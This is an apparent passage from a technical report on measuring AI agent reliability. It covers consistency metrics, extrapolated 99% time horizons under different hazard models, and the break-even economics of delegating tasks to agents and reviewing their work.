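Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure such problems separately from average success. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, they propose twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and software faults. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

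Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were GAIA's 165 general research and file-handling questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked. Overall reliability, which excludes accuracy and safety, improved moderately on τ-bench over the period and barely at all on GAIA. They conclude that large gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

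The word "reliability" can mislead here, because their consistency score is as high when an agent fails a task every time as when it succeeds every time. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 at both extremes and 0 at one half. The GPT-5 pattern would score about 0.67, or 0.73 as measured from five runs. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* leaderboard, which the same group maintains, the top six agents have outcome scores between 0.64 and 0.72, although their accuracy ranges from 20 to 75 percent.

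The two agents have similar consistency scores but differ greatly in how often they would repeat a success. The chance that two runs both succeed can be calculated from the accuracy and the consistency score. If the leaderboard's accuracy is an average over the five runs, the 75 percent agent, with a consistency score of 0.64, would solve a task it had solved before about 85 percent of the time. The 20 percent agent, with a better score of 0.72, would do so only about 56 percent of the time, because much of its consistency comes from tasks it always fails. An employer who wants to hand over tasks the agent has already done would much prefer the agent with the lower consistency score.

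For the same reason, a better model can look less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models often match or beat larger ones on consistency, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Another likely reason is that an improving model solves a task sometimes before it solves it every time, so its consistency score falls when it starts to solve tasks it used to always fail.

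Khanal and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they studied how variation changes with task length. They ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks, which take humans from under five minutes to over two hours. The success rate on single runs fell from 76 percent on the shortest tasks to 52 percent on the longest. For the four strongest models, results varied about 2.5 times as much on tasks over 30 minutes as on shorter ones, but for the weakest models they varied less on the longer tasks. Most of the extra variation follows directly from the success rates, though the researchers call it a sign of capability. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93 percent of the shorter tasks and 83 percent of the longer ones, which alone makes the variance 2.2 times larger, close to the reported ratio of 2.5.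 The reported ratio is therefore little evidence of whether the model solves the same long task twice.

In Rabanser and colleagues' robustness tests, most models coped well with software faults and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, though how much varied greatly between models. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. An employer who has seen an agent succeed at a task once can't be sure it will succeed again when a colleague phrases the request differently.

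Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and only calibration has improved consistently. When newer models report 80 percent confidence, they succeed closer to 80 percent of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and reports 80 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than older ones.

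The tests cover only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, so the results may not hold for longer work or better scaffolds. Discrimination would still be very valuable to an employer. If an agent fails the same one task in five every time and its confidence shows which one, people can do that task and leave the other four to the agent, instead of having to check all five.

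## Can the horizon at 90 or 99 percent be measured, or only inferred?

So far researchers can only infer the horizon at 90 or 99 percent. No published set of tasks is large enough, or free enough of errors, to show how long a task can be before an agent fails more than one time in a hundred. The quoted 99% horizons come from fitting a curve to success rates in the middle of the range and extending it to 99%. Several curves fit METR's data about equally well in the middle, but for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, they give 99% horizons from about 20 seconds to about 10 minutes.

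### What a measurement would take

In the note on the measure's limits, a researcher at METR estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent passes 300 tasks in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and a worse agent does so even less often, so a perfect score is good evidence of a success rate of at least 99 percent. If the agent fails a few tasks, 300 are too few. An agent at 99 percent would fail three on average, but an agent at 98 percent would fail three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

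METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, built to study reliability, has 99 tasks in each of four length bands. Even a perfect score in one band would show only that the true success rate is at least about 97 percent. Repeating each task adds little information, because runs of the same task usually have the same result.

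The tasks must be varied, because a narrow set could miss the kind of task the agent fails at in real use. Many would also have to be very short, since today's agents probably have very short 99% horizons. METR points out that such tasks are harder to design and that it is harder to get reliable human times for them.

Errors in the tasks are a bigger obstacle. If 2 percent of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent scores 98 percent. The curve then stays below 99 percent at every task length, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. The METR researcher therefore wants the share of wrongly scored tasks to be well below 1 percent. Even if that share were half a percent, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent on the sound tasks to score 99 percent overall. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1, that would cut the 99% horizon from about 7 minutes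 to under 4.

Careless slips by the agent have the same effect. One of the alternative curves in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) assumes that an agent fails one in 200 of even the easiest tasks. That rate was loosely inspired by research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. An agent or person that failed more than one in 100 of the easiest tasks would have no 99% horizon.

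A 90% horizon is much easier to measure. By the same calculation, 29 passes in a row on different tasks are good evidence of a success rate of at least 90 percent, and a suite would still work if 1 or 2 percent of its tasks were broken. An employer with a steady supply of one kind of work can measure higher success rates than a public benchmark can, because it may have hundreds of checked examples of that work.

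### Constant hazard

Without a measurement, any estimate of the 99% horizon depends on an assumption about how agents fail. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, describes this with the hazard. An agent's hazard is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. The length of the stretch is the time a human would need to complete it.

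The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this explains METR's data. His reasoning is that a long task consists of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If an agent has an even chance of getting through Monday's work and an even chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has a one in four chance of finishing a two-day task. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. With h for the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

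p = 0.5^(t/h)

and the horizon at any success rate p is

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This gives an 80% horizon about a third (0.32) as long as the 50% horizon, a 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. At high success rates, the horizon is nearly proportional to the share of failures allowed, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent, or from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, divides it by about ten.

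Ord drew this curve over METR's plots for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He called for a formal comparison but didn't run one. The constant-hazard curve fits the newest models poorly. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, it gives an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 70 minutes, and METR's alternative fits at most double that figure.

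### Falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) ran a formal comparison in a blog post. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the constant-hazard formula:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, it rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, it falls, so the longer an agent has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. At k = 0.6, each doubling of the time survived cuts the hazard by about a quarter.

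Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. Larger models had a lower hazard throughout, but k showed no clear relation to model size. Hamilton warns that he estimated two correlated parameters from limited data and that the fits for weak models are shaky.

These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone hadn't convinced him, since he expected any curve with an extra parameter to fit better. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low k would explain this, but its estimated k was about the same as that of other agents.

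METR's own curve, the log-logistic, also has a falling hazard whenever its slope is 1 or less. The data aren't enough to distinguish it from the Weibull curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a combined model slightly favored METR's. The two were also about equally accurate when METR tested them on task families left out of the fit.

### What each curve implies

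The table extends each curve from a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Everything below the first row is extrapolation.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 | Log-logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 3 h | 1 h 11 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 1 h 20 min | 18 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 9 min | 38 min | 5 min |
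| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds | 7 min | 20 seconds |

The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of 3 at 80 percent, 6 at 90 percent, 10 at 95 percent and 30 at 99 percent. The last column is closest to METR's published curve for Opus 4.6, which gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. Another defensible fit to the same model's results uses the common slope that predicted best in METR's tests, about 0.83, and the shorter 50% horizon that goes with it. That fit gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes.

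The Weibull k and the log-logistic slope aren't interchangeable, so comparing the table's second and last columns doesn't show which curve is more pessimistic. A Weibull curve needs a k of about 0.72 to be as steep at its midpoint as a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. With a 12-hour 50% horizon, that Weibull curve has a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the log-logistic. The gap can be larger when the curves are fitted to actual results. Ord reports a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic one, and Hamilton found gaps of 10 to 100 times at success rates of around 99.9%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

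Other curves diverge even more. In one of METR's alternatives, based on the Cauchy distribution, predicted success drops from 100 percent extremely slowly as tasks get longer. If this curve gave an 80 percent horizon of a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, its 99 percent horizon would be a few trillionths of a second. In METR's test, it was less accurate than the leading curves on left-out tasks, but those tasks hardly tested its predictions at 99 percent. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart by testing agents on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 largely independent tasks if agents fail around one in 10,000.

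### Why a horizon curve can't show how agents fail

Ord prefers the Weibull curve partly on the assumption that an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at any given moment, falls as it works through a task. But METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it doesn't fall within any single task.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the hazard is constant on both kinds, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. The agent then succeeds on 73 percent of one-hour tasks, 58 percent of two-hour tasks, 45 percent of four-hour tasks and 36 percent of eight-hour tasks. With only one kind of task, a constant hazard and the same 73 percent at one hour, the success rate at eight hours would be 8 percent. The average falls slowly because nearly all of the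 agent's successes on long tasks are on easy ones. A Weibull fit to these averages would give a k below 1, though no task has a falling hazard.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao shows that any log-logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises, however quickly. In a simulation with a constant hazard on every task and a wide spread of difficulty, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, close to the 0.6 that Ord took as typical of real agents.

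The slope is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so published figures are enough to check this. Nearly every leading model METR has measured since early 2025 meets this condition. For those models, the curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, and more tasks or a better fit wouldn't show which is right. This undercuts Ord's reason for abandoning the constant hazard, because a k below 1 for every model is expected if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and METR's repeated runs show that they do.

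### What repeated runs add

The missing information is how often an agent solves the same task twice. If the hazard is constant, completing a two-hour task twice is as hard as completing one comparable four-hour task, since both require four hours without failure. If the hazard rises during a task, two runs of the two-hour task are easier, because neither reaches the later hours, when failure is more likely. If the hazard falls, the four-hour task is easier, because failure is least likely in its last two hours.

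Zhao therefore asks how much longer a task must be for one success on it to be as unlikely as two successes on the original. The answer, measured in doublings of task length, is 1/k. The hazard is constant if this value is 1, rising if it is below 1, and falling if it is above 1. For GPT-5 on METR's older task suite, the estimate is 0.30, so solving a one-hour task twice was about as likely as solving a 75-minute task once. Under a constant hazard, the equivalent would have been a two-hour task.

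Zhao applied this to METR's public run data, with 20 models on the newer suite and 33 on the older one. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method of analysis, the 95 percent interval for 1/k never lay entirely above 1. METR's runs thus provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, but they don't rule it out. Many of the combinations reuse the same data, so they aren't 600 separate tests.

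Zhao found signs of a rising hazard for the strongest models, but they were clearer in some data than in others. On the older suite, all five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which avoids failures caused by a shared server problem. On the newer suite, that comparison was possible for five models and gave the same result for three. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two exceptions, with an estimate of 0.57 and an interval from 0.28 to 1.05. When Zhao kept only the newer suite's tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 1.

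The method needs several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task are independent, apart from the difficulty of the task itself.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- The log-logistic curve is the right description of success against task length.
- A two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour task.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths, and a long task may be harder from its first minute. Zhao's estimates could therefore mean that errors build up as an agent works, or that longer tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Errors in the human times probably don't explain the result, since ordinary measurement noise would push the estimates toward a falling hazard. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation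 and reports having personally checked the proofs and results.

If the hazard does rise within tasks, the very short 99% horizons in the table would come from a few tasks in every length band that the agent can't do. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a kind of task when it takes a person 12 hours. If k is 2 for this kind of task, the agent would be 99 percent reliable on versions that take about an hour and a half. Its average 99% horizon could still be 20 seconds because of the tasks it can't do. Its failures would then be concentrated on particular short tasks, which an employer can find by trial. Under a constant hazard, the failures on any one kind of task would be slips that could happen at any moment.

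### Experiments that lengthen the same task

Researchers can avoid the second and fourth assumptions by building one kind of task at several lengths. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with four synthetic tasks and nine models in 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the model had to keep track of account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments or apply a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, it had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. A program checked every answer exactly, so there were no broken tasks or lenient graders.

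A constant chance of failure per step best described 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed near perfect up to some number of steps and then collapsed. On the hidden chain, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B solved every chain of two or four links, 87 percent of those with eight links and 13 percent of those with 16. A constant chance of failure per link would have given about 76 percent at 16 links. DeepSeek-V3 went from 67 percent at eight links to 27 percent at 16, where a constant chance of failure predicts 45 percent. The rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so any single figure is rough. The drops for the stronger models still suggest that the chance of failure per link rises with the length of the chain.

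As a second sign of a rising hazard, Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the hazard counts only runs that are still correct, while accuracy per step also includes runs that have already gone wrong. Models rarely recovered after an error, and a wrong balance at step five will usually mean a wrong balance at step six. Accuracy per step would therefore fall even if the chance of making the first error never changed.

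The experiment also separates the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text a model has to read. Giving models a shortened history, with the important state carried forward, made success fall faster as tasks got longer. Giving them all the instructions in a single turn lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same. These models thus seem to fail on long tasks because of the number of dependent steps, the mechanism Ord had in mind in 2025.

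These results don't give a 99 percent horizon for current agents, because the models are mostly from 2024 or early 2025 and the tasks are artificial, with length measured in steps instead of human time. Mittal's projections to real benchmarks are also wrong. The paper predicts 42 percent success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 61 percent per step, but its own formula gives 0.61^8, or about 2 percent.

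The relation between steps and human time depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, and the score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. An extra hour of software work evidently adds far more risk of failure than an extra hour of document work, so a suite that mixes the two will have a flatter curve than software alone. Because the tasks differ from one length to the next, the scores can't show whether the hazard changes within a task.

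Khanal and colleagues also checked the runs for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and repeats the same actions or contradicts what it found earlier. They identified meltdowns by a sudden jump in the disorder of an agent's tool choices over five steps, with thresholds set on examples that people had labeled. This method flagged up to 19 percent of runs by the strongest open models, more than for weaker ones, apparently because strong models attempt more ambitious plans. The hazard rises sharply when a run melts down partway, and an agent that melted down on a small share of tasks would struggle to reach 99 percent success at any task length where meltdowns occur.

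Zhao suggests combining these approaches on realistic work. Agents would repeatedly attempt the first one, two and four hours of the same task, and researchers would sometimes plant an error to see whether they recover. Nobody has done this on tasks like METR's.

### Forecasts at 50 percent and at 99 percent

In *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe the same data at different levels. He says the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. He recommends that researchers publish how success rates are spread across tasks, measured with repeated attempts, instead of a single curve.

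All the curves are centered on the 50% horizon, where the data are, so they give the same growth rate for it. If a curve also keeps its shape from one model to the next, its 99% horizon grows at that rate, as does its 80% horizon.

But small changes in the curve's shape that hardly affect the 50% horizon change the 99% horizon greatly. The table extrapolates 99% horizons from the 50% horizons and slopes that Zhao fitted on METR's newer suite. Zhao's values differ somewhat from METR's own. One column uses each model's own slope, and the other uses the slope of 0.83 that METR's best-predicting fit implies for all models.

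| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Own slope | 99% horizon, own slope | 99% horizon, common slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 3 h 8 min | 0.90 | 70 seconds | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 4 h 1 min | 0.79 | 44 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4 h 54 min | 0.80 | 57 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 4 min | 0.61 | 20 seconds | 2 min 42 s |

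With a common slope, the 99% horizon grew three and a half times in ten months, exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, but with separate slopes the 99% horizon shrank by more than two thirds. The common slope is the better guess because it predicted left-out tasks better. However, that test measured predictions of success at all task lengths, and METR's suite has too few tasks to show whether agents' rare failures on easy work are becoming rarer at the same rate as their frequent failures on hard work.

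## At what success rate does it pay to give a task to an agent?

The break-even success rate is the lowest rate at which giving a task to an agent costs no more than giving it to a person. It can be 15 percent for one task and 99 percent for another, even if a person would charge the same for both. It depends mostly on how much it costs to have someone check the agent's work and how much harm a wrong result does if the check misses it. An employer can usually estimate both.

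### The break-even formula

The calculation needs six quantities:

- H is what it costs to have a person do the task.
- A is the cost of one agent run.
- V is the cost of reviewing the result.
- p is the agent's success rate.
- c is the share of the agent's failures that review catches.
- L is the loss from a missed error, including refunds, lost customers and any later work that relied on the wrong result.

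Suppose for now that the person never makes mistakes, that the reviewer never rejects a correct result, and that a person redoes the whole task whenever the reviewer catches a failure. The employer always pays A + V. The agent fails with probability 1 − p, and a failure costs H if the reviewer catches it and L if not. The expected cost is

A + V + (1 − p)(cH + (1 − c)L)

Using the agent pays if this is no more than H. The break-even success rate is therefore

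p = 1 − (H − A − V) / (cH + (1 − c)L)

The top of the fraction is what the employer saves when the agent succeeds, and the bottom is what an average failure costs. An agent that saves $1 per success and costs $10 per failure breaks even at one failure for every ten successes.

Suppose a task costs $200 to do by hand, $5 to run with an agent and $25 to review. If review catches every failure, the break-even success rate is 15 percent. If review catches 90 percent of failures and each missed one costs $2,000, the break-even rate is 55 percent. If each missed failure costs $20,000, it is 92 percent.

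Without review, every failure costs L, so the break-even success rate becomes 1 − (H − A)/L. That is 90 percent for a $2,000 loss and 99 percent for a $20,000 loss.

When errors are expensive, catching more of them in review matters much more than making review cheaper. With a $20,000 loss, halving the cost of review lowers the break-even success rate by less than a percentage point, while raising the share of errors caught from 90 to 99 percent lowers it from 92 to 57 percent.

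Assuming that a person redoes the whole task is often too pessimistic. If a caught failure costs $50 to fix, the break-even success rate for the $2,000 loss falls from 55 to 31 percent. The rate for the $20,000 loss hardly changes, because missed errors account for nearly all the cost.

### When review pays for itself

An employer who uses an agent must also decide whether to check its work. Review costs V and prevents a loss of L − H each time it catches a failure, so it pays when V is less than (1 − p) × c × (L − H). In the example, this gives three ranges:

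| Loss from a missed error | Cheapest to use a person | Cheapest to use an agent with review | Cheapest to use an agent without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | below 55% | 55% to 98.5% | above 98.5% |
| $20,000 | below 92% | 92% to 99.9% | above 99.9% |

When each failure costs $2,000, an unreviewed agent with a 95 percent success rate costs $105 per task on average. That is well below the person's $200, but the same agent with review costs $49. An employer who compares the unreviewed agent only with the person would stop reviewing its work too early.

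Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar rule but lets the reviewer choose how long to look. A longer search is more likely to find an error, but each extra minute helps less. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the agent's error rate is above 0.85 percent. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent and less than a minute at 1 percent.

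In this model, about 0.85 percent of results contain a missed error in both cases. A better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until the agent is good enough that the reviewer stops checking. This conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo finds that it holds only roughly if the reviewer stops at the first error.

Before it stops checking the agent's work, the employer also has to know the error rate is low enough. Lijo uses the same test, which requires about 300 straight passes to show a 99 percent success rate. In the $200 example, the employer needs about 190 correct results in a row on the same kind of task if an error would cause a $2,000 loss, and about 2,100 if it would cause a $20,000 loss.

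Lijo also shows how an employer who can't put a price on errors can calculate the break-even loss per error, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in errors per task. He applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be too hard for it. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got 84.5 percent right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and got 60 percent right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task and added about a quarter of an error, so using it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct.

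### When people make mistakes too

Comparing the agent with a flawless person sets the bar too high. If the person fails with probability e and nobody checks their work, having the person do the task costs H + eL. The break-even rate for an unreviewed agent becomes

p = 1 − e − (H − A)/L

If an error costs $20,000 and the person errs on 2 percent of tasks instead of none, the break-even success rate for an unreviewed agent falls from 99 percent to 97 percent. For a reviewed agent, it falls further, from 92 percent to 78 percent. The person's errors cost an average of $400 per task, twice the wages, and the agent's reviewer catches errors that nobody would have caught in the person's work.

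Many employers also review people's work. The cost of review is then the same for the agent and the person, so it cancels out, and the reviewed agent breaks even at a success rate of 89 percent.

As L grows, the labor saving relative to L, (H − A)/L, shrinks toward zero, and the break-even rate for unreviewed work approaches 1 − e, the person's own success rate. An unreviewed agent therefore has to be about as reliable as the person it replaces when errors are very costly, but it can be much less reliable and still pay when errors are cheap.

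### Retries and when to stop

An employer can run the agent again after a failure before handing the task to a person. If review is perfect and each run has the same independent chance of success, the agent needs 1/p runs on average, so each accepted result costs an average of (A + V)/p. In the example, a correct result from an agent with a 50 percent success rate would cost $60 on average.

But repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so a first failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task. Another run costs A + V and saves H if it succeeds. With perfect review, it is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success, given its failures so far, is above (A + V)/H. That threshold is 15 percent in the example, the same as the break-even rate for the first run.

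Only a third of METR's tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon gave mixed results, so its chance of success on these tasks drops from 50 percent on the first run to 17 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two. The employer therefore spends least by trying the agent up to twice and handing the task to a person if both runs fail. The average cost per task is $130 with one try, about $128 with two and $132.50 with three, so the second try saves less than $2.

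When a program can check the results, many more retries are worthwhile. If a perfect automatic test costs nothing, the stopping point falls to a 2.5 percent chance of success. If the agent's success rates are spread smoothly across tasks, with the same average and the same agreement between runs, the agent is worth running up to ten times.

Imperfect review has the opposite effect, because every extra run is another chance for a wrong result to get through. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and review catches 90 percent of failures. If a person takes over after one failed try, 5 percent of tasks end in a missed error. If the employer reruns the agent until the reviewer accepts something, and the runs are independent, 9 percent do. Another run, like the first, is worthwhile only if the agent's current chance of success is above the break-even rate, which is 55 percent with a $2,000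 loss. An agent that starts at 80 percent is therefore worth running once, but if its runs agree as much as GPT-5's, its chance after one failure is only 27 percent, too low to justify a second run.

### OpenAI's calculation for office work

OpenAI has published a calculation like this for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work done on a computer (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of them, other professionals compared the work of models and people without being told which was which.

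A person takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these 220 tasks, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's work takes 109 minutes and costs $86. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about four and a half minutes and cost less than a dollar. If nobody checks the result, that is 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than a person.

The calculation counts a model's work as a success only if the graders preferred it to the person's. They preferred GPT-5's work 39 percent of the time. Otherwise the person does the task from scratch. With one try, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the savings if the person keeps asking the model until it succeeds. In the table, a number below 1 means using the model is slower or more expensive.

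| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Savings in cost, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Savings in cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87x | 0.90x | 0.46x | 0.53x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08x | 1.13x | 1.28x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12x | 1.18x | 1.39x | 1.63x |

Running a model and reviewing its work costs about 24 percent as much as having a person do the task, and takes about 28 percent as long. If review is perfect, these are also the success rates at which a model breaks even on money and time. GPT-4o loses money because its success rate is below 24 percent, while o4-mini's is just high enough to save time.

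The gains from repeated tries depend on GPT-5 having the same chance of success on every task and every try. If its repeated attempts agreed with each other as often as its runs on METR's tasks, its chance of success after one failure would be about 13 percent. That is below break-even, so the employer should stop after one try. Patwardhan and colleagues think their calculation is too harsh on the models, because a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Both effects are plausible, but they didn't measure either.

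The definition of success is also strict. Other experts rated only about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic, and most often called it acceptable but worse than the person's. If an employer accepted everything that wasn't bad or catastrophic, GPT-5 would succeed on about 82 percent of tasks, and a single try would make the work more than twice as fast. Lijo varies the time it takes to fix a failure, from none to a full redo, and gets speedups between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Even a perfect model couldn't do better than 3.56 at GPT-5's speed, because someone still spends 109 minutes reviewing.

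All of these figures leave out the errors that review misses. The experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing work, or nearly 2 percent of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If review missed one in ten of these errors and each missed error cost about $30,000, the losses would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saves per task on one try. The calculation also leaves out people's own mistakes and the time spent reviewing their work, which makes the models look worse than they are.

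### When the person deciding doesn't bear the loss

The formula treats the employer as a single decision-maker, but often a worker decides whether to use an agent and how carefully to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that choice. The worker can do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. As in the formula above, the worker redoes the task after catching an error, but in this model the redo can fail too.

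Huang and colleagues prove that it is best for a worker to delegate everything or nothing, because the benefit of delegating rises in proportion to the amount delegated. A slight change in ability can therefore switch the best choice from one to the other. Workers who are good at checking delegate and check the results, while those who are slow at the task and check poorly delegate without checking. Adding a cost to the model that rises faster than the amount delegated leads some workers to delegate only part of the work and makes the switch smoother.

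Lijo saw a similar switch in an experiment with AI reviewers. His instructions set a cost for each check and each missed error, so that a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained a mistake. When the reviewers were told the rate was 2 percent, three quarters of them checked nothing. At 5 percent, about half checked every line, and at 10 percent or more, all of them did. The experiment used only one model, which was told the costs, so it doesn't show how people behave.

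A worker usually bears less of the loss from an error than the employer does. Suppose a missed error costs the company $20,000, but the worker acts as if it cost $2,000. The worker will delegate once the agent's success rate reaches 55 percent, although delegating saves the company money only from 92 percent. If the agent improved from 50 to 60 percent, the worker would start using it, and the company's expected cost per task would rise from $200 to $902. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where a more capable AI can lower the quality of work by people who are poor at checking. Rewarding workers for checking reduces the problem if the employer can see how much they check.

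Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a reading as correct only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. The AI's help cut the time per case by about a third. By Lijo's method, using it was worthwhile only if avoiding an extra wrong reading was worth less than the time taken by about six unaided readings. The difference of two cases between the clinician's scores could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the example as a way to estimate their model's inputs, not as a test of the model.

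*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that, across the economy, the cost of running agents is falling fast, while the cost of checking their work can't fall nearly as quickly because it depends on human time. As a result, a growing category of work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that doesn't pay for all the harm its errors cause will find it profitable to use agents on such work without checking them. In the example, if the company pays only $2,000 of a $20,000 loss, its break-even success rate without review falls from 99 percent to 90 percent.

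The formula supports Catalini and colleagues' emphasis on checking. In the $200 example with a $2,000 loss, making agent runs free would lower the break-even rate only from 55 to 54 percent. They also doubt that AI can do the checking, because the reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model that did the work, which would mean a low c in the formula. How quickly the unverifiable category grows depends on how much tests and other tools can shorten human review, and theory can't settle that.

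The cost of checking or redoing work also changes from day to day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a company that automates some cases and sends the rest to a fixed team of experts. Each case sent to the team delays all the cases behind it, so using a person costs more when the queue is long. If a person costs $200 and a failure by an unreviewed agent costs $2,000, the agent breaks even at a 90 percent success rate. If delays add $400 to the cost of using a person, the break-even rate drops to 70 percent. Wang and Rachev prove that the company should accept riskier automated decisions as the queue grows and send more cases to people when the AI becomes less reliable. If too many cases arrive while the AI is performing badly, no rule can keep errors down without the queue growing forever.

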